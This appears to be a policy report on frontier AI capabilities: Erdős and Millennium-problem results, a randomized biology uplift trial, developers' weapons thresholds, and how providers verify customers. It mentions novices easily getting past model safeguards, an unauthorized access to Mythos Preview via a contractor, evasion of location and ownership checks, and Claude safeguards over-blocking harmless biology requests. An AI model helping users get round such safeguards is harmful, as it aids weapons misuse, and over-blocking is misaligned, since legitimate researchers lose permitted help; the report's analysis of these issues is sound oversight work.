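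Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. These raised Astra's total to five solved problems and the total cost to over $220,000, so the three extra solutions cost very roughly $67,000 each. Most of the money went on 172 failed attempts at the 63 problems that Astra never solved, whereas it succeeded in all six attempts at one problem and all four at another. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, its 14 successes would have been spread over about a dozen problems instead of five. A customer who pays for more attempts therefore gains much less than the average success rate suggests.

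The Lean requirement makes the test harder than ordinary mathematics. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, the written proof was 18 pages long and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines. A mathematician willing to read ordinary proofs might get more solutions for the same money, but would have to spend time checking them.

By 29 October, people and models together had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). OpenAI released many of those solutions on a single day.

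### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August. By 21 September the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts by the model, grouped into 372 families of related results.

OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to the model, and 372 of them (roughly 9%) led to a published result. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 and special cases for another 27%. On those figures, the model fully solved about 6% of the problems. OpenAI has not published a list of the failures, and such a list would help outsiders judge what the model cannot do.

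The average result took ChatGPT Pro about three hours of computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. OpenAI made almost 11 attempts per result, so if failed attempts cost the same, it spent about $1,100 to $11,000 on each result, excluding the cost of checking it.

Checking has gone much more slowly. Leech and colleagues say that 42% of the results have a complete Lean certificate. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counted 127 of the 372, or 34%. A certificate shows that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the original problem. According to Leech and colleagues, nobody had done this for any of the results four days after the release.

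OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction on which the other two depended. The company also revised 14 others, though Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in frontier mathematics. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts connected with his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one of those had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

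In late November there was still no count of confirmed results. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, an expert at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. The release is therefore strong evidence that the model can solve many open problems, but the figure of 372 is still OpenAI's own.

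Outsiders have done more to check a later result from OpenAI. On 26 October the company announced that an unreleased model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. This is the first half of one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. A committee of five outside physicists, convened by OpenAI, checked that the Lean code matched the problem and accepted the result on 10 November. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the members "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI has not published.

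### Choosing questions and using the answers

A research group tries to learn from a proof as well as confirm it. In September the same internal model that wrote the 722 manuscripts produced a solution to another Millennium problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Mathematicians told NPR that they believed the proof was correct but had learned very little from it. "The paper is not written for humans," said Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later found that the Lean code did not match the written proof. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

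A company that only needs to know whether a statement is true can rely on a certificate, provided that an expert has checked the formal statement, but a group that wants to develop the method has to understand it. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) describes the first attempts to understand OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a claim about how hard it is for computers to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. The proof has a Lean certificate, but Aaronson's wife, who has worked towards such a proof for years, found the text unclear and full of references to earlier work that it did not explain.

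People may not need to understand every proof if the next model can build on it directly. A research programme could then continue without a human expert at each stage, but someone would still have to decide when to stop paying for it.

There is less evidence on whether models can choose research questions. Some of the problems in OpenAI's release are so specialised, or so contrary to what experts believed, that several mathematicians suspect the model came up with them rather than anyone at the company. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not answer when *Scientific American* asked about this. Even if the mathematicians are right, posing a question that a model can answer is easier than finding one that will still matter to a field in ten years.

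The Yang–Mills proof is a good example of a model continuing a person's research programme. It builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that ten Balabans could have finished the work by the 1990s. This supports Amodei's view that a shortage of talented labour is the main thing holding up some discoveries. But Witten knows of no comparable groundwork for the second half of the problem. He guesses that a solution is far off, though he could soon be proved wrong given the pace of the past year.

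### Research on AI itself

In a more direct test on AI research, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents could not recall the answers because the papers were unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

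People chose the questions, so the study is mainly evidence about judgement. It suggests that agents become able to build and run experiments before they can turn them into research that a specialist accepts. But the study covers only two papers, and agents that succeeded half the time would still fail on both a quarter of the time. The original authors also knew the subject unusually well and may have favoured their own approach.

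OpenAI made a more limited claim on 6 September, when it said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can work under human direction on well-defined research tasks and complete those that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities.

Even for well-defined tasks, the agents needed help. People intervened in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). That figure excludes failed tasks. If the agents succeeded in 70% of all such tasks, for example, they would have finished fewer than 35% without help. An outside customer whose staff did not know when to intervene would probably finish fewer tasks than OpenAI does.

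Anthropic has tried to measure who directs the work. In September it said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. It did not find a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

These two findings are compatible. Suppose the 26% is a share of working time and Claude did that part instantly. By Amdahl's law, the work as a whole would go about 35% faster (1/0.74 ≈ 1.35). To double the overall pace, Anthropic's staff would also have to do the remaining 74% about one and a half times as fast. The index therefore shows a rapid change in how Anthropic works, but it does not measure how much faster the company makes discoveries.

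### The limits of METR's time horizon

METR, an American research organisation that tests what AI systems can do alone, produces the best-known measure of how long a task a model can handle. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then run models on the same tasks. They fit a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds in half of its attempts. If h is 16 hours and β is 1, the model completes 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. The horizon refers to human working time, so a model with a 16-hour horizon may finish a 16-hour task in much less time.

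METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reported time horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR later corrected its method, which reduced the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May it put Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at "at least 16 hours" and said that its current tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

To locate the horizon, METR needs tasks that are too hard for the model as well as tasks that are easy for it. If a model completes almost everything in the set, the estimated halfway point depends on a handful of failures and the assumed shape of the curve. A better model might then get nearly the same score, or a much higher one by luck. METR could fix this by adding longer tasks, but it would have to pay skilled people to spend days or weeks on each.

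Longer tasks would still leave out much of what a research organisation does. METR sets the goal and scores the result, whereas a research director may spend a year finding out that the goal was wrong. A model with a time horizon of several months would be very useful to a customer with good questions, but that result would not show that the model could run a research programme.

### Who discovered the enzyme system

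There is a dispute over how much Claude contributed to one discovery in biology. Anthropic said in September that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* (2026). A research group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to the New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

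If the group is right, people had chosen the question and spent years on it before Claude contributed. Claude may still have added something important, such as an interpretation that the group had missed. A fair test would give the model only what other scientists knew before the group shared its work, and measure how far the model got.

Two mathematicians working on the Navier–Stokes problem, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, have made a similar complaint. They alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. In both disputes, outsiders cannot easily distinguish what a model worked out from what people had supplied. A customer who puts unpublished findings into a hosted model may face the same difficulty when claiming credit later.

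### What outside customers lack

Some of these results came from models anyone can pay to use, while others depended on a developer's private model, money or staff.

| Result | Model | What an outside customer would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Two Erdős problems in the capped run | GPT-6 Astra, before release | Very little, since Epoch AI has published its code and Astra is now on sale |
| The 722 manuscripts | An unreleased OpenAI model | The model |
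| Navier–Stokes | The same unreleased model | The model, and possibly the budget |
| Engineering for two AI papers | Claude Opus 4.8 | Specialists able to judge the results |
| OpenAI's research intern | OpenAI's agents | Research staff who set the tasks and step in |
| 26% of Anthropic's AI research | Claude | Anthropic's researchers, code and computers |

Money explains less of the gap than one might expect. OpenAI put millions of dollars' worth of computing into the Millennium problems, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, and few university departments could afford that. But the 722 manuscripts were cheap to produce on average. OpenAI says nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. If so, a customer with the same model could do much the same work without OpenAI's staff. Sutherland advises treating OpenAI's claim as unverified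 until the company releases the model and others repeat the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

OpenAI's staff played a larger part in an earlier set of results. In August, the company announced ten mathematical advances by Astra. It said that the model had generated the arguments and that staff had helped to prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs (OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*). eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* points out that OpenAI did not disclose how much guidance Astra received or what the failed attempts cost.

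Sometimes a customer's only obstacle is not knowing what to ask. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes a commentator who says that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable later obtained one of the ten results in their ordinary chat interfaces. A developer that tries thousands of problems learns which ones a model can solve, and it shares that information with everyone when it announces a success. However, repeating a result is easier than finding it, because the customer already knows that a proof exists.

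Results were more modest in the second round of First Proof, a challenge set by mathematicians, which admitted only systems built on publicly available models. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Scientific American, 2026) reports that the results earned a "C–" and that people had to make "heroic interventions" to extract the useful work from large amounts of poor output. That round was in June, and Astra is stronger than the models tested.

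Working mathematicians are using the models available to them. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in August, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Some of the rise may reflect more disclosure rather than more use. Still, thousands of customers with mathematical training now appear to be getting real help.

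The gap between developers and customers may be temporary. OpenAI says it is working on a responsible release of its model but has given no date, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), an independent panel of mathematicians, asked laboratories in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use.

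Until then, a government that cuts off a customer takes away less than the most famous results suggest, because the customer never had access to the model that produced them. On Bloom's 68 problems, a customer who lost Astra and had to use Claude Fable 5.1 would go from two solutions to none under the same budget. Even without a government order, a developer that keeps its best model to itself denies customers far more mathematical results than that.

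## Whether the help reaches the laboratory and the workshop

An API can deliver a complete proof or a working program, but it can give a laboratory or workshop only designs and instructions, and somebody still has to handle the samples or machine the parts. Most of the evidence on how much such instructions help comes from biology, because developers and governments count biological weapons among the most serious risks from AI.

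### A trial with 153 beginners

The largest trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the first group had freer access than ordinary customers do.

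All participants could use a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They received safety training but no instruction in other techniques, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them. The five tasks represent the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure, which the researchers fixed in advance, was the share of participants who completed the three core tasks.

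| Measure | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks, researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Core tasks, forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Core tasks, actual result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Growing cells, all participants | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Growing cells, participants with near-full attendance | 62.5% | 79.7% |

The models made no significant difference to the main result. They may have helped people grow cells, the easiest of the core tasks. That gain narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance among all participants, but met it among those who attended nearly every session. The result for regular attenders is less reliable because people who keep attending a trial are not a random selection of those who started it.

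### What a trial of this size can rule out

The result is strong evidence against the large effect that experts had predicted. If each participant using the models had a 27% chance of finishing, we would expect about 21 of the 77 to finish, and the probability of four or fewer finishing would be around one in a million.

The trial could easily have missed a smaller effect, even a near doubling of the success rate. Hong and colleagues calculate that if models raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would detect the improvement only 36% of the time. It would detect a rise to about 17% in 73% of cases.

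*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, explains why the main measure is so insensitive. The chance of completing all three tasks is the product of the chances of completing each, so few people finish and one or two lucky participants can change the result. If the models' only effect were to make people 1.25 times as likely to succeed at growing cells (the gain in the table), the share completing all three tasks would rise from 6.6% to about 8.2%, or one extra person in a group of 77.

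Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that models multiply the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Because the interval includes 1 and values below it, the models could have had no effect or reduced the chance of success. They put the probability of some benefit at about 86%. They also broke the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate at 21 of them.

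The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project. Participants did not have to find a laboratory, buy materials or join the tasks into one continuous process. On the other hand, they had only eight weeks, and many used the models poorly. Two in five, for example, never uploaded a photograph of their work.

### Poor technique or poor advice

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), who work with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the think tank RAND, went through the participants' conversations and notebooks for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that bad advice was partly to blame for the trial's result. Some readers took that result as proof that tacit knowledge protects laboratory work from novices with chatbots.

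To begin one core task, assembling DNA, people had to choose which fragments from a supplied list to join and by what method, which they could do at a computer. Of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials, 12 completed the task. According to their notebooks, 27 of the 60 used the wrong fragments in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. The 12 who succeeded were 41% of the remaining 29, whose plans could have worked. The original analysis made the difficulty seem to lie in the handwork, because it recorded that 56 of the 60 had requested the right materials, but many had requested wrong fragments as well.

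If all 60 had started with a correct plan and done equally well at the bench, about 25 would have completed the task. This assumption is generous because people who chose the wrong fragments may also have been worse at the bench work. Even then, doubling the success rate at one task would raise the share completing all three only from about 5% to about 11%. A second trial of the same size would probably not distinguish 11% from the internet group's 6.6%.

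Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. They expect a new trial could find more uplift. METR's time horizon also rose sharply between the two generations, though it mostly covers software tasks. But nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, so it is unknown how much more they help with laboratory work, if at all.

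Trials take too long to keep up with new models. One of the organisers, writing for METR (2026), recalls that four new frontier models came out while the participants were working, and that the study took four people more than a year. It cost $1.9 million, about as much as a good written benchmark in biology. The organiser thinks skilled staff are scarcer than money and recommends running such trials every six months.

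### Why written scores run ahead

Novices gain far more from models on tasks they can complete at a computer than they do in the laboratory. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices biology questions and programming problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The models were of roughly the same generation as those in the laboratory trial. People using them were 4.16 times as accurate as people with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets of questions that experts had also answered, novices with models scored higher than experts with only the internet, although the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question.

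A ratio of scores isn't quite the same as a ratio of success rates, but the gap between 4.16 and 1.4 is large enough to need explaining. One cause is that in a test question, an expert has already decided which facts matter and described them in the right terms, whereas a novice at the bench may not notice that anything is wrong until days later. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often did better than novices using them. On one test of virology troubleshooting, experts averaged 22%, novices with models 28% and the latest models alone between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Some of the gap between novices with models and models alone arises because the novices used older models.

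Novices also struggle to reject bad answers. Joe Torres, one of the laboratory trial's authors, told the newspaper that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

Small errors also accumulate over a long procedure. Suppose a project has 22 steps, a model's advice is right 90% of the time at each, and nobody catches the mistakes. All 22 steps would go right only about 10% of the time, compared with 80% if the advice were 99% accurate. Real projects have better odds because people can repeat a failed step, but only if they can tell which one failed. An improvement from 90% to 99% on a written test might therefore make a much larger difference than nine points in a laboratory.

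Some techniques are also easier to show than to describe. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Models also have trouble interpreting the untidy results of real experiments. OpenAI introduced a test of 100 routine laboratory tasks in November. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* gives one reason for the new test, which is that existing tests use images that scientists had selected for publication.

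How much manual skill matters is still disputed. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to misusing biology takes only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. The trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells without a teacher, which surprised the researchers, who had thought people learn this skill from a mentor. But over 90% of each group did not complete the three core tasks, even with a free laboratory and materials.

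Automation could let a customer avoid the manual work altogether. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments and run the instruments. People built the laboratory, prepared and restocked its materials, stepped in when equipment failed and interpreted some of the results. AutoDNA worked only with DNA and similar molecules, not with living cells. A remote customer of such a laboratory would need less skill, but the laboratory's operator, as well as the AI provider, could refuse the work.

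### How developers classify their models

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of independent notes on the company's policy, a model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic harm. The second, CB-2, concerns novel weapons.

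Anthropic rewrote its CB-2 threshold this year. The earlier version covered models that could help teams with expert support and moderate resources. The new version requires a model that could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, but it seems to raise the threshold, since a model could save an expert team months of work without being able to replace its best scientist.

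In September, Anthropic decided to treat Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The evidence in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) is largely a comparison with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the company's tests and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic says these weaknesses limit how well the model can substitute for scarce human expertise.

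The finding on Opus 5.5 is therefore only as reliable as the one on Mythos 5.1. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence on the Mythos 5.1 decision and notes that the decision depended on evaluations requiring a lot of human work. As far as the reviewers know, Anthropic had not introduced a new automated test for CB-2 since May. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 before its release, but only for its possible effect on AI research, so its tests do not confirm the judgement on weapons.

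Anthropic gives a model the CB-1 classification, and adds safeguards, when it can't confidently rule out that the model could help a novice make a weapon. The classification doesn't mean that anyone has seen this happen. OpenAI and Google also strengthened their precautions in 2025, when they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons, Hindustan Times reports. This caution is compatible with the trial's result, because the trial tested older models and could not rule out a moderate effect.

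Two models with the same classification can have different safeguards. Anthropic also treated Claude Opus 5 as a CB-1 model in July, but gave it looser restrictions than Claude Fable 5. Zvi pointed out in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 looked slightly better at virology than Mythos 5, Fable 5's less restricted counterpart, and asked why Fable needed stricter safeguards. Anthropic attributed the difference to Opus 5's other limitations, such as wasting effort on checking its own work. Opus 5.5 has the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5.

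These safeguards also affect legitimate science. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic reduced the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August because too many had stopped harmless requests. Anthropic kept the restrictions on fields such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can serve medicine or weapons. Earlier safeguards were easier to get past. Nearly 90% of the participants in Zhang and colleagues' study reported little difficulty getting such information from 2025 models.

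### A test with conventional arms

There is no equivalent of the biology trial for conventional weapons, but the Law Reform Institute ran a simpler test, described in Just Security. The Institute asked publicly available models from four leading American developers plain questions about several categories of military equipment on the US Munitions List. A specialist who had previously helped the State Department decide what the list covers judged the answers and found that every model had produced information likely to be export-controlled in at least one category.

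The institute did not try to get round the models' safeguards, so a determined user might have obtained more. But a model that failed in most categories could still count as a positive result. The institute has not published the categories because they could help readers evade the rules, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

Nobody built anything from the answers to check whether they were accurate. The specialist's judgement shows that the information was probably of a kind the law restricts, but it doesn't show that a customer could use it to make a working part. The institute also didn't compare the models with a search engine or a textbook, so the test can't measure uplift.

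One advantage of a workshop over a biology laboratory is that an engineer can often measure a part and find out within minutes whether it matches the drawing. But an error in the drawing itself may not show up until somebody tests the whole device.

### Who is likely to gain

The same multiplier adds more to a higher chance of success, so the trial's estimates matter more for customers who are already likely to succeed. If models make success 1.4 times as likely, a novice with a 5% chance gains two percentage points, while a trained group with a 50% chance gains 20. The trial does not show that trained groups get the same multiplier. Theirs might be higher, because they can spot a model's mistakes, or lower, because they already know much of what is in its answers.

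All the evidence on trained people comes from written work. In 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students, and the model improved the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant. A newer trial, reported in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, had a clearer result. Biologists with doctoral-level training scored 0.64 out of 1 on written plans with a model and 0.37 with the internet alone, though even their best plans were not fully workable. The results with novices give reason to doubt that the whole gain would carry over to a laboratory.

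An equivalent laboratory trial with experts would be much harder to run. METR's author explains that experts are difficult to recruit, success is harder to define when the research is new, and dangerous subjects need closer supervision. Britain may be able to pay for such work. Its new AI Biosecurity Lab has £100 million in public money and promises of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

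For now, the missing evidence matters most for small skilled groups, which mainly lack labour. They still have to obtain a laboratory and materials, and other people may notice what they are doing when they try.

A state programme may gain little from help with known methods. It would gain most from a model that could contribute something its scientists could not, which is closer to what CB-2 describes. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not reached the CB-2 threshold but called the decision much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that, without safeguards, the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

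A state would have to get round those safeguards or qualify for an exemption. Anthropic lets organisations apply to its Life Sciences Verification Program if the safeguards impede their biological research, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). A weapons programme could look much like a legitimate applicant, since it may share its institute, scientists and equipment with vaccine research.

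## Whether a provider can tell who is calling and for what purpose

A provider has to know who is calling if it wants to block a weapons programme but still serve vaccine researchers in the same institute. Providers' methods for finding out range from checking who pays the bill to studying an account's requests over several weeks. None of these methods directly shows who will benefit from the answer, which is what a government usually wants to know.

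### Accounts, payment and location

An account links a series of requests to a secret key and usually to a payment method, so the provider can bill the customer and close the account. The provider can't be sure who is using the key, because a customer may share it, lose it or give it to a contractor. A payment card adds some evidence of identity, since a bank has normally checked who the cardholder is, but the cardholder may not be the user.

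In April 2026, a small group got into Claude Mythos Preview without permission by combining one member's access as a contractor for Anthropic with an informed guess about where the model was. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, relays Bloomberg's report that the group got in on the day Anthropic announced the model. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments", according to The Next Web.

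The group was still using the model when Bloomberg published its story. It reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks, which may be why its behaviour had not exposed it. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was "bound to happen", because thousands of people probably had access across the 40 or so companies in the programme. Vetting the companies does little to prevent leaks unless they also control which of their staff and suppliers can access the model. Lindner thought China had probably gained access too, but offered no direct evidence.

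Providers also see the network address a request comes from, and can refuse addresses in excluded countries. This is easy to do and stops people who make no effort to hide their location. But a VPN can disguise the address, and a company's requests often come from a rented data centre far from its offices. Even an accurate location doesn't reveal who controls the customer, since a company in Singapore may be a subsidiary of a Chinese one.

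### Ownership and resale

Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (4 September 2025) bars organisations whose ownership puts them under the control of a region where Anthropic doesn't offer its products, such as China, wherever they operate. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such regions. Anthropic explained that excluded companies had kept using its services, for example through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. It argued that their home governments could compel them to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and feared that they would use Claude's outputs to train rival models.

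TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) described the rule as the first public move by a major American AI company to block customers because of foreign ownership. Anthropic adopted the rule even though it could affect hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

Ownership can be hard to establish. Suppose an excluded company holds 60% of a firm in Singapore, which holds 60% of a firm in Britain. The excluded company controls both firms through majority stakes, but multiplying the stakes gives it only 36% of the British one. Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify how to calculate indirect ownership. Its broader wording about control would probably cover the British firm anyway, if Anthropic found out about the chain. Company registers don't always name the real owners, and an investor with 40% may control a firm through board seats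 or loans.

The rule also doesn't cover an independent company that has no excluded owner but sells its access to customers who do have one. The provider then sees one approved customer instead of the many unknown ones behind it. OpenAI forbids resale, proxying and any use by outside customers in Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for vetted security workers. It also tells members to keep the workspace they use for the programme separate from any that serves the public. This should make resale easier to spot, because an account meant for ten analysts should not produce as much traffic as a popular app.

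There is little public evidence on how well such rules work. Anthropic confirmed in its announcement that excluded companies were getting access but didn't say how many, and OpenAI's ban doesn't show how often customers break it.

Authorised resellers create a milder version of the same problem. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude through their clouds and deal with the customers themselves. According to the security site Botcrawl, OpenAI has acknowledged that it has a less direct view of the user, the user's systems and the purpose of a request on third-party platforms. It said it might therefore limit access to its more permissive cyber models there, and for customers whose data it does not retain. Anthropic retains Mythos and Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, including requests that arrive through other companies' platforms. This lets Anthropic study the requests, though it may still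 have to ask the cloud company who sent them.

### Identity and nationality

OpenAI introduced identity checks for organisations in April 2025 as a condition of using some advanced models, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now sets different requirements for businesses and individuals. A business may have to give its legal name, address, registration number and intended use, which OpenAI can compare with official records and screen for risk. An individual must show an original government ID from a supported country and, if asked, take a selfie. Customers who fail verification keep their existing access.

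Anthropic asks for much the same things, but only for "a few use cases", according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. These include certain capabilities and routine integrity checks. An outside company, Persona, collects and stores the documents and selfies.

These identity checks show that a real person with a genuine-looking document was behind the account on the day of the check, but not who sends requests afterwards or whether that person is acting for someone else. A newly registered company with accurate papers may exist only to hide its client.

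Even so, verification makes it harder to operate on a large scale. OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation, so someone who wants 1,000 verified accounts needs documents for 1,000 people, whereas 1,000 email addresses cost almost nothing. This is a serious obstacle to a copying operation that needs huge numbers of replies, but a small one to an intelligence service that needs one good account.

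Neither company's check tests nationality. Both accept driving licences, and OpenAI also accepts residence permits and work authorisation cards. An engineer from an excluded country who lives in Canada could presumably pass with a Canadian licence. This suits a provider that aims to serve residents of permitted countries, but it doesn't help one whose government forbids service to foreign citizens. Anthropic found this in June 2026, when it could not sort its users by nationality. Passports would help, although some people hold two. For a business account, the provider would also need to know the citizenship of every employee who used it, not only the person who completed the check.

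### Purpose and permission

A provider can ask customers what they intend to do. OpenAI asks applicants to Trusted Access about their organisation, their security skills and the work they want to support, and it reviews each request before granting access.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) set out three levels of access in May. Ordinary users of GPT-5.5 got the standard safeguards. Verified defenders got fewer refusals on tasks such as analysing malware and checking that a fix works, but safeguards still blocked the theft of login details and attacks on other people's systems. A smaller group could use GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised attacks, such as penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to try to break into its systems. From 1 June, individuals with access to the most permissive models had to use phishing-resistant logins, which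 make it harder for an outsider to take over a vetted account.

A request usually doesn't show whether the user has permission to attack a system. A penetration tester and a criminal may ask the same question about the same server, but only the tester has a contract with its owner. A provider could ask to see the contract, or have the customer place a code on a website to prove they control it. But it would have to do this for every target, and some contracts are confidential. OpenAI said in May that wider access would depend on stronger confidence in who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether they have authorisation.

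An institute can also describe a real vaccine project accurately in its application, get approval and then use the same account for something else. The application is still useful because the provider can compare the customer's behaviour with the stated purpose.

### Screening behaviour

Of these kinds of evidence, only observed behaviour shows what customers are actually doing. Anthropic used it to detect the Chinese state group GTG-1002. If a classifier's score for a request or reply passes a threshold, the provider can refuse, send the request to a weaker model or ask a person to review the account. The provider can also look for patterns in one account's requests, or compare accounts to find groups that share payment details or send nearly identical requests.

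Hostile users are rare, so any screening method, even an accurate one, can flag mostly innocent accounts. Suppose 100 of a provider's 1,000,000 accounts are hostile, and a detector is right 99% of the time about both hostile and innocent accounts. It flags 99 hostile accounts and 9,999 innocent ones, so only about 1% of the accounts it flags are hostile.

The same result follows from Bayes' rule, which gives the odds that a flagged account is hostile:

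odds after a flag = odds before × (share of hostile accounts flagged / share of innocent accounts flagged)

Before the flag, the odds that the account is hostile are 1 to 9,999. The flag multiplies them by 0.99/0.01, or 99, which makes them 1 to 101. The flag is strong evidence, but the account was so unlikely to be hostile beforehand that it is still probably innocent.

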